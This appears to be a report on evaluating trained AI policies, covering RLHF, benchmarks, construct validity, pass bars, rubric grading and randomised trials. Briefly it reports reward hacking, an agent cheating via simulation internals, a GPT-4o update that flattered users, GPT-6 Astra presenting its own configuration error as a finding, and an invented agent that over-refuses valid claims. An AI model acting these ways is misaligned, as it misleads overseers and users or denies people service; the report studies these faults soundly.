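# Evaluating trained AI policies for usefulness, usability and safety

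## What a trained policy is and the three things it is judged on

Evaluating a trained AI policy means testing whether a system that has learned its behaviour gives people something of value, whether they can operate it, and whether it avoids harm. "Policy" is a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The policy is the learned rule that determines what the system does or says next, given what it has observed. In symbols, it is π(a | h), the probability of action a given the history h of observations so far. Because many policies work with probabilities, the same request can produce different answers on different runs, so one good demonstration proves little.

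### How training produces a policy

For example, a robot arm might sort parts from a conveyor into bins. Its observations are camera images and joint angles, and its actions are motor commands, sent many times a second. An engineer writes a reward that gives, say, one point for each part that lands in the right bin and subtracts five for a collision. The learning algorithm runs the arm through many attempts, often in simulation, and keeps adjusting the policy so that actions that led to high total rewards become more likely.

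A refund agent is a language model that reads a customer's messages, the shop's rules and the order record, then either writes a reply or calls a tool that refunds the money. Nobody can write a formula for a good reply to an angry customer, so training relies on people's judgements. Lambert (2025) describes the basic method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. People then compare its answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a separate reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

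The usual reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a single score r(x, y), and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(rater picks y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that the rater picks that answer. The final stage then looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the language model as it stood before this stage, KL measures how far the new policy has moved from it, and β sets the price of moving.

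### Why the training score cannot serve as the evaluation

The formula includes that penalty because developers do not fully trust the score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, warns that a policy that drifts too far may exploit weaknesses in the reward model without getting any better. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) describe how, when this happens during training, the score keeps rising while the policy's behaviour stops matching what people prefer.

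Ackermann and colleagues trace the gap to a shift in the data. The reward model learned from answers that an early version of the language model wrote. As training changes the policy, its answers become unlike the ones the raters saw, and the reward model's scores become unreliable. The proposed remedy gives more weight to the old comparisons that resemble the policy's current output. It needs no new labels, and it led to better policies on summarisation and chatbot data. The corrected score is a better training target, but it is not an independent check, because the policy has still been trained to raise it. Where a program can check the answer, as with code that must pass a test, developers can reward passing the check instead of predicting what people would prefer, though a policy can still learn to pass without doing the job.

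Even a perfectly accurate reward has the problem of adding unlike things together. The robot arm's reward gives 95 points to a policy that sorts 100 parts an hour with one collision, but only 90 to a policy that sorts 90 parts an hour with no collisions. Neither total reflects whether a worker can stop the arm, because the engineer gave no points for that.

Human ratings also combine the criteria. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". They acknowledged that these aims conflict, for instance when a user wants help with something that would injure others. Yet their interface showed two replies and typically asked the user to pick the more helpful and honest one, so each choice combined both judgements. They used the same interface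 to collect training data and to compare models.

A year later, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, separated the judgements. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes a question-answering chatbot called Sparrow, which raters tested in two tasks. In one, they chose the best of several replies, which yielded a preference rate. In the other, they received one of Sparrow's 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening", and tried to make the chatbot break it. Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of these conversations, and raters preferred its replies more often than those of the baseline models.

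This was real progress, but the 8% violation rate is an imperfect measure of safety. Some of the rules concerned correctness or helpfulness, and the rate comes from conversations with people who were trying to cause a failure, which most ordinary users are not. Glaese and colleagues also found that their training could amplify bias between groups of people. This harm appears only across many conversations, so counting broken rules in single conversations misses it.

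### Where the three criteria come from

The vocabulary for judging software as a tool dates largely from the 1980s, when computers reached people who were not specialists. Brian Shackel, a human factors researcher, asked whether a product does what people need, whether they can work it successfully and whether they feel it suits them, and weighed the answers against the cost. In 1993 the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen organized similar ideas by dividing usefulness into utility and usability. Utility is whether the functions could in principle do what people need, and usability is how well people can use those functions. He divided usability further into ease of learning, efficiency, ease of remembering, few errors and satisfaction.

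The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives the current standard definition of usability in *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), which it reviewed and confirmed in 2023. The standard defines usability as the effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction with which particular people reach particular goals in a stated context of use. Effectiveness is how accurate and complete their results are. Efficiency compares those results with the time, effort, money and materials used. Satisfaction is how well the experience meets the users' needs and expectations, and questionnaires such as the System Usability Scale measure it. The context of use consists of the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their surroundings. The definition includes context because ISO treats usability as an outcome of use, not an attribute of the product. For example, a refund agent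 that suits a clerk at a desk may not work for a customer on a phone who is writing in a second language.

Satisfaction cannot replace the other measures. *Tool use*, a textbook chapter (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025), cites Nielsen and Levy's comparison of 57 studies. Users mostly preferred the system they performed better with, but in many cases they preferred the one that was measurably worse for them. This is another reason to be cautious about policies trained on what raters like.

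Safety is a concept from engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines it as "freedom from unacceptable risk", where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The later edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), changes the wording to risk "which is not tolerable" but keeps the idea. Some risk always remains, and how much is tolerable depends on the context and on what society accepts at the time. The assessment has to cover both intended use and misuse that a supplier could reasonably foresee. The guide also discourages the adjective "safe" where it adds no information, and recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet". Calling a refund agent safe therefore means little without stating how often it causes harm, how severe the harm is, and how much of it is acceptable.

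### Where the borders are in dispute

These traditions define usability differently. In Nielsen's scheme, a car with no reverse gear lacks utility, but under the ISO definition it has a usability failure, because drivers cannot do what they set out to do.

Health care has a more practical version of the dispute. *Bridging the Gap* (Salwei, Morse and colleagues) reports the position of the Coalition for Health AI, which consulted clinicians, developers, regulators and patient advocates. While treating safety separately, the Coalition calls an AI tool useful when it brings tangible benefit to care and is also valid, reliable and usable. There is a good argument for making usability part of usefulness, since an accurate tool that does not fit the way a clinic works may benefit nobody. But a developer cannot tell from a low combined score whether to retrain the model or redesign the screen.

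Usability and safety also overlap. Hornbæk and colleagues describe usable tools as ones that people can use safely, and they give counting hazardous actions as one way to measure Nielsen's "few errors". ISO lists avoidance of harm as an outcome alongside usability, but also says usability is relevant to reducing the risk of use errors. Safety depends partly on usefulness, since the 1999 guide lists benefit to the user among the factors that determine tolerable risk. A tester can count the harms a system causes without knowing what good it does, but would find it harder to decide how many are too many.

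This report measures usefulness, usability and safety separately. Usefulness is the value people get from the policy's behaviour, compared with what they would have had without it. Usability is how well the intended people can direct, understand, correct and stop the policy. Safety is the avoidance of harm to users, third parties and property, judged by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, whatever the cause. One incident can count under more than one measure. If a clerk misreads a confirmation screen and pays the wrong person, the misreading is a usability result and the lost money is a safety result. Honesty is not measured separately. A false answer lowers usefulness, and it also counts against safety if someone is harmed by acting on it.

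Three invented cases make the division concrete, each with a pass on two criteria and a failure on the other.

- A refund agent settles most claims in minutes where customers used to wait days, and customers and staff alike find it easy to direct. It also pays anyone who quotes a stranger's order number. It is useful and usable, and it fails on safety.
- A robot arm raises a sorting line's output, even after allowing for stoppages, and has neither hurt anyone nor damaged anything. When it halts, the line workers who are supposed to run it cannot tell why or restart it, and have to wait for an engineer. It fails on usability.
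- Another refund agent writes clearly, accepts corrections and has never paid out wrongly. It achieves this by declining nearly every claim, valid ones included, and sending the customer to the clerks who handled refunds before. Customers gain nothing. Declining harmless requests in this way is over-refusal, and here it makes the agent useless.

### Terms for the tests

Testers usually examine a policy as part of the system people use, which also includes its instructions, tools, filters and interface. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of a model that recognises objects for a self-parking car. A good score for the model does not establish that the car is safe, because the car also has to steer precisely and avoid obstacles.

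A benchmark is a fixed, usually public set of tasks with a scoring method, so that different systems face the same test. A benchmark for the refund agent might contain 200 claims with known correct outcomes. The agent's completion rate is the share of tasks it finishes correctly, and its compliance rate is the share in which it breaks none of the written rules it received. Completion under policy (CuP) is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. CuP is the only term here in which "policy" means written rules.

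Many outputs have no single correct answer. A tester writes a rubric for these, which is a list of points to check, such as whether the reply states the amount and date of payment. An automatic grader is a program or language model that scores outputs in place of a person. A simulated user is a language model that plays the customer, so a tester can run thousands of conversations without recruiting anyone.

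An A/B test usually gives each real user one of two versions at random and compares the results, although Askell and colleagues used the term for people choosing between replies shown side by side. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail, as Sparrow's participants did. A confidence interval is a range, calculated from a sample, that shows how precisely the sample estimates the true rate. Eight failures in 100 trials give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%, so the true failure rate could plausibly be half the observed rate or nearly double it.

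Formal safety evaluation covers three further kinds of work. Verification, in the strict sense, is a mathematical proof that a system meets a precise specification, for example that a robot arm never enters a marked zone. Xia and Zhu use the word more broadly, for any confirmation that a system meets its requirements, including confirmation by running the system. Severe-risk testing follows a published framework to examine whether a model could contribute to very large-scale harm, such as a biological weapon attack. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context.

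## Deciding what is tested, for whom, and what counts as passing

No test result could contradict the requirement "the refund agent should be helpful and safe", because it leaves open how helpful, how safe and for whom. A test plan replaces it with claims that could turn out to be false. Testers write the plan before they run anything, in this order:

1. Freeze the system under test. Record the model version, instructions, tools, filters and interface, and change none of them until testing ends.
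2. State the context of use that the results are meant to cover.
3. List the decisions that the results must inform.
4. Turn each criterion into a claim that a measurement could contradict.
5. Fix a pass bar for each claim, which is the score the system must reach.
6. Say which criteria are blocking, so that failing one stops release whatever the other scores are, and which the team only tracks.

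A shop has to decide how people will use an agent before it can decide how many mistakes to accept, because it can accept more from an agent whose payments a clerk approves than from one that pays on its own.

### Testing the whole system

Xia, Zhu and colleagues distinguish model-level evaluation, which examines a model by itself, from system-level evaluation, which examines the complete product. Filters, access to tools and interactions with users can all change what the product can do. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, shows how the same weakness takes different forms in different settings. A general-purpose model that makes things up may invent a historical fact. A customer-service chatbot with this weakness may invent a refund policy, and an agent with a payment tool may process the wrong refund or tell the customer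 it has paid when it has not.

A test of the model alone can therefore miss serious failures. It can also exaggerate them, since a filter may catch a bad reply before the customer sees it. Singapore AISI recommends that testers reach the system the way users do, with the same tools and filters and any memory of earlier conversations. The copy of the system used for testing should be isolated from live services, so that a test refund moves no real money.

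The number of agents is part of the system too. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The budget for the 100 test patients therefore covered treatment for only 14 of them, and 28 had sepsis. The agents had to choose how much of one goal to give up for the other. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part of the program.

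With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for two of the other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On the second task, a news recommender that had to trade page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. So a good result for a single agent did not predict how a team would behave, and a small gap on one task did not predict a small gap on the other.

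On the sepsis task, the teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data and less likely to fix a harm they had noticed. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though they explained the recommender results less well. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety for the whole program and have the manager write a safety specification. The evidence is narrow, because all the models came from one company and both tasks forced a conflict between safety and business goals, but it still justifies testing the arrangement that will go live. If a shop splits refunds between an agent that reads claims, one that checks orders and one that pays, it should test all three together.

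### What the results will decide

The purpose of a test affects how to run it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives an example in *Best Practice* (2026). Testers who want to know the most a model can do may rewrite their prompts over several runs to reduce refusals. To learn how a customer-facing product will perform, they should use prompts and tasks that resemble what customers send. A score from the first kind of test would overstate how well the product performs for customers.

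*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, also builds each evaluation around an organisation's own objectives. A commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights warns that organisations that skip this step can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk.

The shop might have three options: let the agent pay refunds alone, have a clerk approve each payment, or keep the present process. To choose the second, it needs to know how often clerks notice the agent's mistakes. Testing the agent alone can't measure this, so nobody will collect the data unless the plan lists clerk approval as an option.

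### Checking that a test measures the right thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the quality the test is meant to measure. A score with poor construct validity can overstate or understate that quality.

τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline and retail customers under written rules, gave credit for work that no one had done. In one task a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund, and the agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. The scoring program checks mainly whether the database ends up in the correct state. As *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out, an agent that does nothing also leaves the database correct. A do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail ones.

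SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, had the opposite fault, in that some of its tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had this fault, which is about 16% of the whole benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests could account for much of the shortfall.

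For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers defined the quality they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, including those of "harmlessness". A test of whether a refund agent is "safe" may have the same problem.

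Testers should start with the easiest check of construct validity, writing down what the term covers and what it leaves out, then looking for parts of the definition that no task tests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls such gaps construct underrepresentation. Testers can also run trivial agents, such as one that does nothing and one that approves every claim. A high score for either means the tasks or the scoring are faulty. They can also read a sample of passes and failures by hand to catch correct answers that the scoring program rejects.

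Correlations between scores provide further evidence of what a test measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics benchmarks to explain that scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and that the correlations should also separate that ability from others (discriminant validity). If a helpfulness score correlates more strongly with the length of the agent's replies than with correct settlements, it is probably measuring length. The most demanding check is whether the score predicts what happens after release, which a team can test only once it has data from real use.

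### Choosing the tasks

The tasks in a test represent a much larger set that the system will face, so it matters how testers choose them. Bean and colleagues found that 12% of benchmarks took all their tasks from easily available data, and another 27% took some of them from such data. They give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A good score on that exam does not show that a model can handle large numbers.

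For a refund agent, the natural source of test cases is the shop's record of claims. Testers can divide the claims by type, such as late delivery or damaged goods, and sample randomly from each type in proportion to how common it is. But the record covers only customers who were willing to contact a clerk, and a chatbot available at midnight may attract different customers with different requests.

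Random sampling also misses rare cases. If one claim in 1,000 comes from someone using a stranger's order number, a random sample of 200 claims has an 82% chance of containing none. Testers therefore need to write such cases or collect them from past incidents, and report them separately from the ordinary claims.

Suppose a system handles 190 of 200 ordinary claims correctly, but only 25 of 50 fraudulent ones. The combined score is 86%, which describes neither group. If fraud is rare in real use, weighting the groups by how common they are gives almost 95%, which hides that half the fraud attempts succeed.

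### Setting pass bars

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes two kinds of passing criteria. Hard gates are absolute limits for severe or irreversible harm, and for anything where a regulation sets the limit. The guide allows no failures in benchmark tests for illegal content and high-stakes topics such as self-harm. Comparative thresholds, used where there is no obvious absolute limit, require the system to do at least as well as a reference point, such as the people who do the job now, a similar product or the previous version. A system can meet a comparative threshold and still be bad if the reference point is also bad.

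Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, sends a chatbot 1,600 prompts and by default requires safe replies to at least 95% of them. Even if the chatbot meets that threshold, a single failure in a high-stakes category, such as harmful specialised advice, requires investigation and a fix. The general reason for such rules, given in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), is that averaging results into a single risk score can hide a serious weakness behind strong results elsewhere.

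Tracked criteria are measurements the team monitors but would not stop a release over. They often include running cost and response time. However, Levinson and Feldman (2026) note in *From Performance to Purpose* that a capable model may deliver no value if it is too expensive or too slow. A team that expects this problem should set a blocking limit on cost or response time. Not every measurement should be blocking, because a good system that must meet dozens of thresholds is likely to miss at least one by chance.

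For the refund agent, the original requirement could become these three claims. The numbers are illustrative.

| Criterion | Claim | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | On claims sampled at random from a normal month, the agent correctly settles a larger share within an hour than clerks now settle correctly within three days. | The agent's share is equal to or below the clerks'. |
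| Usability | At least 90% of first-time customers using phones, including people writing in a second language, can correct a wrong order number and reach a clerk without help. | More than 10% fail at either task. |
| Safety | In 300 scripted attempts to collect a refund on another person's order, the agent pays nothing. | The agent makes one payment. |

Failing any of the three blocks release, because each sets a minimum the agent must meet to be worth releasing. The shop could track cost per claim and customer satisfaction. In the usefulness test, wrongly declining a valid claim counts as a failure, so the agent cannot pass by declining nearly every claim.

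The safety claim is testable partly because it is much narrower than "safe". It does not cover an agent that reveals a customer's address, for instance, so the plan should either add a claim for that or list it as untested. Even 300 attempts without a failure would not prove that the agent never pays a fraudster, because the number of trials limits how low a failure rate the test can establish.

### Common errors

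Some teams set or change the passing threshold after seeing the scores. IMDA recommends setting thresholds beforehand for this reason, but allows a team to lower one afterwards with proper justification, for example if it has added another safeguard. That is reasonable when the system has changed, but a team under pressure to release can usually find a justification. If the team records the original threshold and the reason for changing it, others can judge whether the change was justified.

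Another error is to use the same tasks for training and testing. *OpenAI Abandons SWE-bench Verified After Finding 59% of Failed Tests Were Flawed* (Moen, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found evidence that the major models had trained on the benchmark's solutions. A team can make a similar mistake without training anything, by rewriting the agent's instructions until it passes a fixed set of tasks. Both IMDA and Singapore AISI tell testers to fix unacceptable failures and retest until they are gone. This is sound advice for repairs, but the final pass shows only that the team has dealt with the cases it knew about. To learn whether the repair works more widely, the team needs similar tasks that it has never used for adjustments.

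The third error is not comparing the AI with current practice. Only 32% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human baseline. An agent that settles 80% of claims correctly would be better than clerks who settle 70% correctly, but worse than clerks who settle 95%. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in “the Wild”* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing the outcomes of a process with and without the AI. It also describes shadowing studies, in which people can see and assess the AI's output but do not act on it. A shop could run its agent this way on live claims while clerks make the decisions, and compare the two before any customer depends on the agent. This would not show how customers respond to the agent, because they would never deal with it.

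## Measuring usefulness

Usefulness depends on what people would have had without the policy, so the direct way to measure it is to let people use the policy for some tasks but not others, and compare the results. That takes weeks and needs willing participants, so most teams start with easier methods that leave out this comparison. These methods can quickly reveal a bad policy and are often enough for choosing between two versions, but they are weaker evidence that the policy makes anyone better off.

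### Completion rates on fixed tasks

The cheapest method is to run the system on a fixed set of tasks and have a program check the results. For the refund agent, the program would compare the final order record with the correct one. This gives a completion rate, or an average reward if the program awards partial credit. Once the tasks exist, a rerun takes only computer time, so a team can repeat the test after every change.

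Computer time can still be expensive, and the score depends on the harness as well as the model. The harness is the software that passes tasks to the model and carries out its actions. Simon Willison, a software developer, describes two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI 3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model scored 99.9% at a cost of $19,000 with OpenAI's own harness, and 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with the benchmark's default harness. OpenAI's harness kept the model's reasoning between requests, so the model could reuse earlier work. A shop that connects the same model through its own software has no reason to expect the higher score.

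An average can also hide how much results vary from run to run. *頂尖AI代理處理日常瑣事力不從心 測試顯示失敗率破三成* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language news story, reports on ShellBench, a test of everyday tasks that draws on over 10 million anonymised records of people using AI agents. Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each failed more than a third of their attempts. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, but when the researchers repeated tasks three times under identical conditions, it succeeded all three times on fewer than half of them. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), which also tests everyday tasks, reports the worst of three runs as well as the average. None of its seven models scored above 23.8 on the worst-of-three measure. The strongest, Claude Opus 5, averaged 51.1 on shopping but only 21.8 on organising team events.

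The pattern of failures affects how a shop can use an agent. Suppose one refund agent always settles the same 80% of claims correctly and always fails on the rest, while another has an 80% chance of success on every claim. Both have a completion rate of 80%. If each claim is run three times, the consistent agent gets 80% of claims right in all three runs, and the erratic one about 51%. The shop could learn which claims the consistent agent can't handle and send those to clerks, but with the erratic agent, clerks would have to check every claim.

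Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how long it takes. Suppose a clerk needs t minutes to settle a claim by hand and c minutes to check the agent's work, and redoes every claim the agent got wrong. If the agent is right with probability p, the average time per claim is

c + (1 − p) × t

which is less than t only when p is greater than c/t. If a claim takes ten minutes by hand and three to check, an agent that is right 80% of the time cuts the average to five minutes. If checking takes eight minutes, because the clerk has to reread the conversation and reopen the order, the same agent saves nothing. And this assumes that the clerk catches every mistake.

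A completion rate doesn't measure the time people spend checking the agent's work or the harm its failures cause. In ShellBench, agents proposed a duplicate or wrong payment in 40.3% of attempts at handling bills. Someone who rarely makes that mistake when paying bills by hand could be worse off with such an agent, even though it gets most payments right.

### Grading open-ended work with a rubric

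A program can check whether a refund reached the right account, but not whether a letter is clear or a household budget is sensible. Testers grade such work against a rubric. OpenAI's *LifeVal*, a benchmark announced in November 2026, uses rubrics to grade 169 everyday tasks, including filling in an application for food assistance in Texas and finding a house in a particular Pennsylvania county.

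To decide which kinds of task to include, OpenAI started from surveys of how people spend their time, then asked a sample of Americans what they would have paid in 2025 for help with each activity. The announcement gave the sample size as 3,995. *LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026), the paper that followed, reports 3,837 completed responses, of which 1,826 were used after excluding everyone who failed any of five comprehension and attention checks. Scaled up to the whole country, the answers come to about $1.7 trillion a year. But the question described "a perfect digital superassistant" that knows the user's preferences and makes no mistakes, so the total is the value of a hypothetical product rather than of any model tested. The survey is better suited to deciding which activities should get the most tasks.

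The task writers had done the tasks several times in their own lives and had seen the results over more than a year. They supplied background files and their own past conversations with ChatGPT, and wrote the rubrics. This makes some apparently subjective questions gradable. For example, some answers to "What should I have for dinner?" are better than others for someone whose tastes and recent meals are known. The model works in simulated websites and accounts, where it can fill in forms and send messages.

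A post on a Korean forum for software developers, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), extracted the LifeVal scores from OpenAI's charts. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 49.3%, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 80.6%. About three quarters of that gain came with GPT-5.4 in March, and GPT-5.6 reached 80.0% in July. With both models at their highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra cost about twice as much per attempt as GPT-5.6 (an estimated $20.04 compared with $9.65) and scored about the same (82.5% compared with 82.6%).

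A score of 80.6% is an average reward, taken over several attempts at each task and then over all the tasks. As the forum post points out, it does not mean that the model completed 80.6% of the tasks, and a rubric can give partial credit. An assistant that fills in a benefits application correctly but never submits it could earn most of the points, even though the applicant would get no benefits.

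The announcement did not explain the grading, but Yang and colleagues did three days later. Two automatic graders, both based on GPT-5.6, examine each attempt. The main one scores each rubric item separately, using the model's reply, any files it made and a record of changes in the simulated accounts. A model that claims to have sent an email but hasn't should get no credit. The other grader checks whether the model cheated by accessing the simulation's internal workings, and gives such attempts zero. To check the main grader, 17 people graded one attempt by GPT-5.5 at each of 30 tasks. Their average score was 83.61%, compared with the grader's 84.20%, and the correlation between the two sets of grades was 0.864. The agreement is good, but the sample is small and covers only one model.

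I would be more cautious about what the score represents than about how OpenAI calculated it.

Many tasks come with notes in which the writer set out relevant personal facts. Performance fell substantially when Yang and colleagues removed these notes, and about as much when they moved the same facts into old conversations. On rubric items that depended only on past conversations, the model succeeded a third of the time. The score therefore measures how well the assistant performs when the user has already written down the relevant facts, which many users won't have done. OpenAI had also used LifeVal for a year to decide what to improve, so scores may have risen faster than performance on similar tasks outside the test. The paper gives no score for people doing the tasks by themselves.

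Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, set a stricter standard by testing models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes rubrics based on the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be content to automate the task. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in the October round, six models were tested on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The top models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65%.

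In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of both leaders. None met the employee standard on any task, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A high score on that index therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's work will be fit to use.

LifeVal and Epoch's test use different tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable. But much of the contrast between "80.6%" and "no task" comes from how each test defines success. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten rubric points, its average score is 90%, but only 35% of its outputs meet all ten. Missing one point can also invalidate the rest of the output. When Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment, it set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer.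 It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A tester should therefore report the share of outputs that are usable without changes, alongside the average score.

Epoch's result is limited because it covers only a few tasks, all from one organisation. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first try. The result of "none on any task" therefore leaves out a task the model could usually do. Work below the employee standard can still be useful as a draft, depending on how long someone needs to find and fix the mistakes.

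Rubrics cost more than automatic checks mainly because experts have to write and review them. LifeVal's tasks went through at least three rounds of human review. Running the models adds to the cost. At the highest effort setting, one attempt at all 169 tasks would cost about $1,600 with GPT-5.6 and $3,400 with GPT-6 Astra.

### Asking which output people prefer

A rubric covers only what its writer thought of. Side-by-side comparison avoids this by asking a judge which of two outputs for the same task is better. OpenAI's *GDPval* uses this method on 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, and its expert judges have to justify each choice in writing. OpenAI selected occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks involve no physical work, so the results don't extend to most manual jobs.

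With several systems to compare, testers usually convert the choices into ratings. The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a strength s and turns the difference s_A − s_B into a probability, with the formula that reward models use for individual answers. The Elo system, which comes from chess, puts that formula on a different scale:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points gives a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^−0.25), or about 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%. Chess federations update ratings periodically, as players complete more games. Testers who already have all their comparisons usually fit all the ratings at once, finding the values that make the judges' choices most probable.

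Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every system's rating changes none of the predictions, so a system can have a high rating even if every system in the comparison is useless. To learn whether a system is useful, testers need to include the current alternative, such as replies written by the shop's clerks. The formula also assumes that a single scale can describe everyone's choices. If judges prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for speed and C to A for warmth, no set of ratings can reproduce all three preferences.

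The larger difficulty is that judges see an output but seldom its consequences. Checking a long answer takes effort, so they rely on features they can notice quickly. A longer reply looks more thorough and is more likely to mention something the judge wanted. Headings and a confident tone make an answer look careful, whether or not it is correct. Judges also like agreement, and a judge who holds a mistaken belief will tend to count a correction as an error. A customer who wrongly believes that a ticket is refundable may prefer an agent that promises to look into it over one that explains the refusal, and will then wait for a refund that never comes. OpenAI had this problem in 2025, when an update to GPT-4o that drew partly on users' thumbs-up ratings made the model flatter people.

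Testers can correct for some of this. One method adds a term for length to the Bradley–Terry formula, replacing s_A − s_B with

(s_A − s_B) + γ × (L_A − L_B)

where L is the length of a reply and γ, which testers estimate from the data, measures how much judges favour longer ones. Suppose A leads B by 100 Elo points, which is a difference of 0.58 on the Bradley–Terry scale. If A's replies are 200 words longer and each extra hundred words adds 0.25, length accounts for 0.50 of the 0.58, and the lead shrinks to about 13 points. The correction can go too far, because a reply may be longer for a good reason, such as stating when the money will arrive.

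No comparable correction exists for agreement with the user, because agreeing is right when the user is right. Using judges who know the correct answer and have time to check helps, but it also makes the method expensive. Four hundred comparisons at ten minutes each take nearly 67 hours. Even then, the result is an opinion about the output, and people can misjudge how much a tool helps them.

### Randomised trials with and without the AI

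METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a case of such misjudgement in its trial *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The trial followed 16 programmers working on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and improve. They brought 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. If the programmers had chosen for themselves, they might have used AI mainly for easy tasks, which would have made it look more helpful than it was.

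Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, so a survey alone would have shown a speedup instead of a slowdown. The finding applies to experienced developers working on code they knew well, with the tools of February to June 2025, and doesn't show how current tools perform.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results and gives reasons not to rely on them.

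| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, original developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later trial covered more than 800 tasks, yet both of its intervals include no change. More data of the same kind would narrow the intervals but would not solve the main problem, which is that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of those who took part said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

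Withholding tasks like these makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI would cut the time by 5% on six of them and by 50% on the other four, which is a saving of 23% across all ten. If the developer withholds those four, the trial would measure a saving of only 5%. This is why METR thinks its estimates are probably too low.

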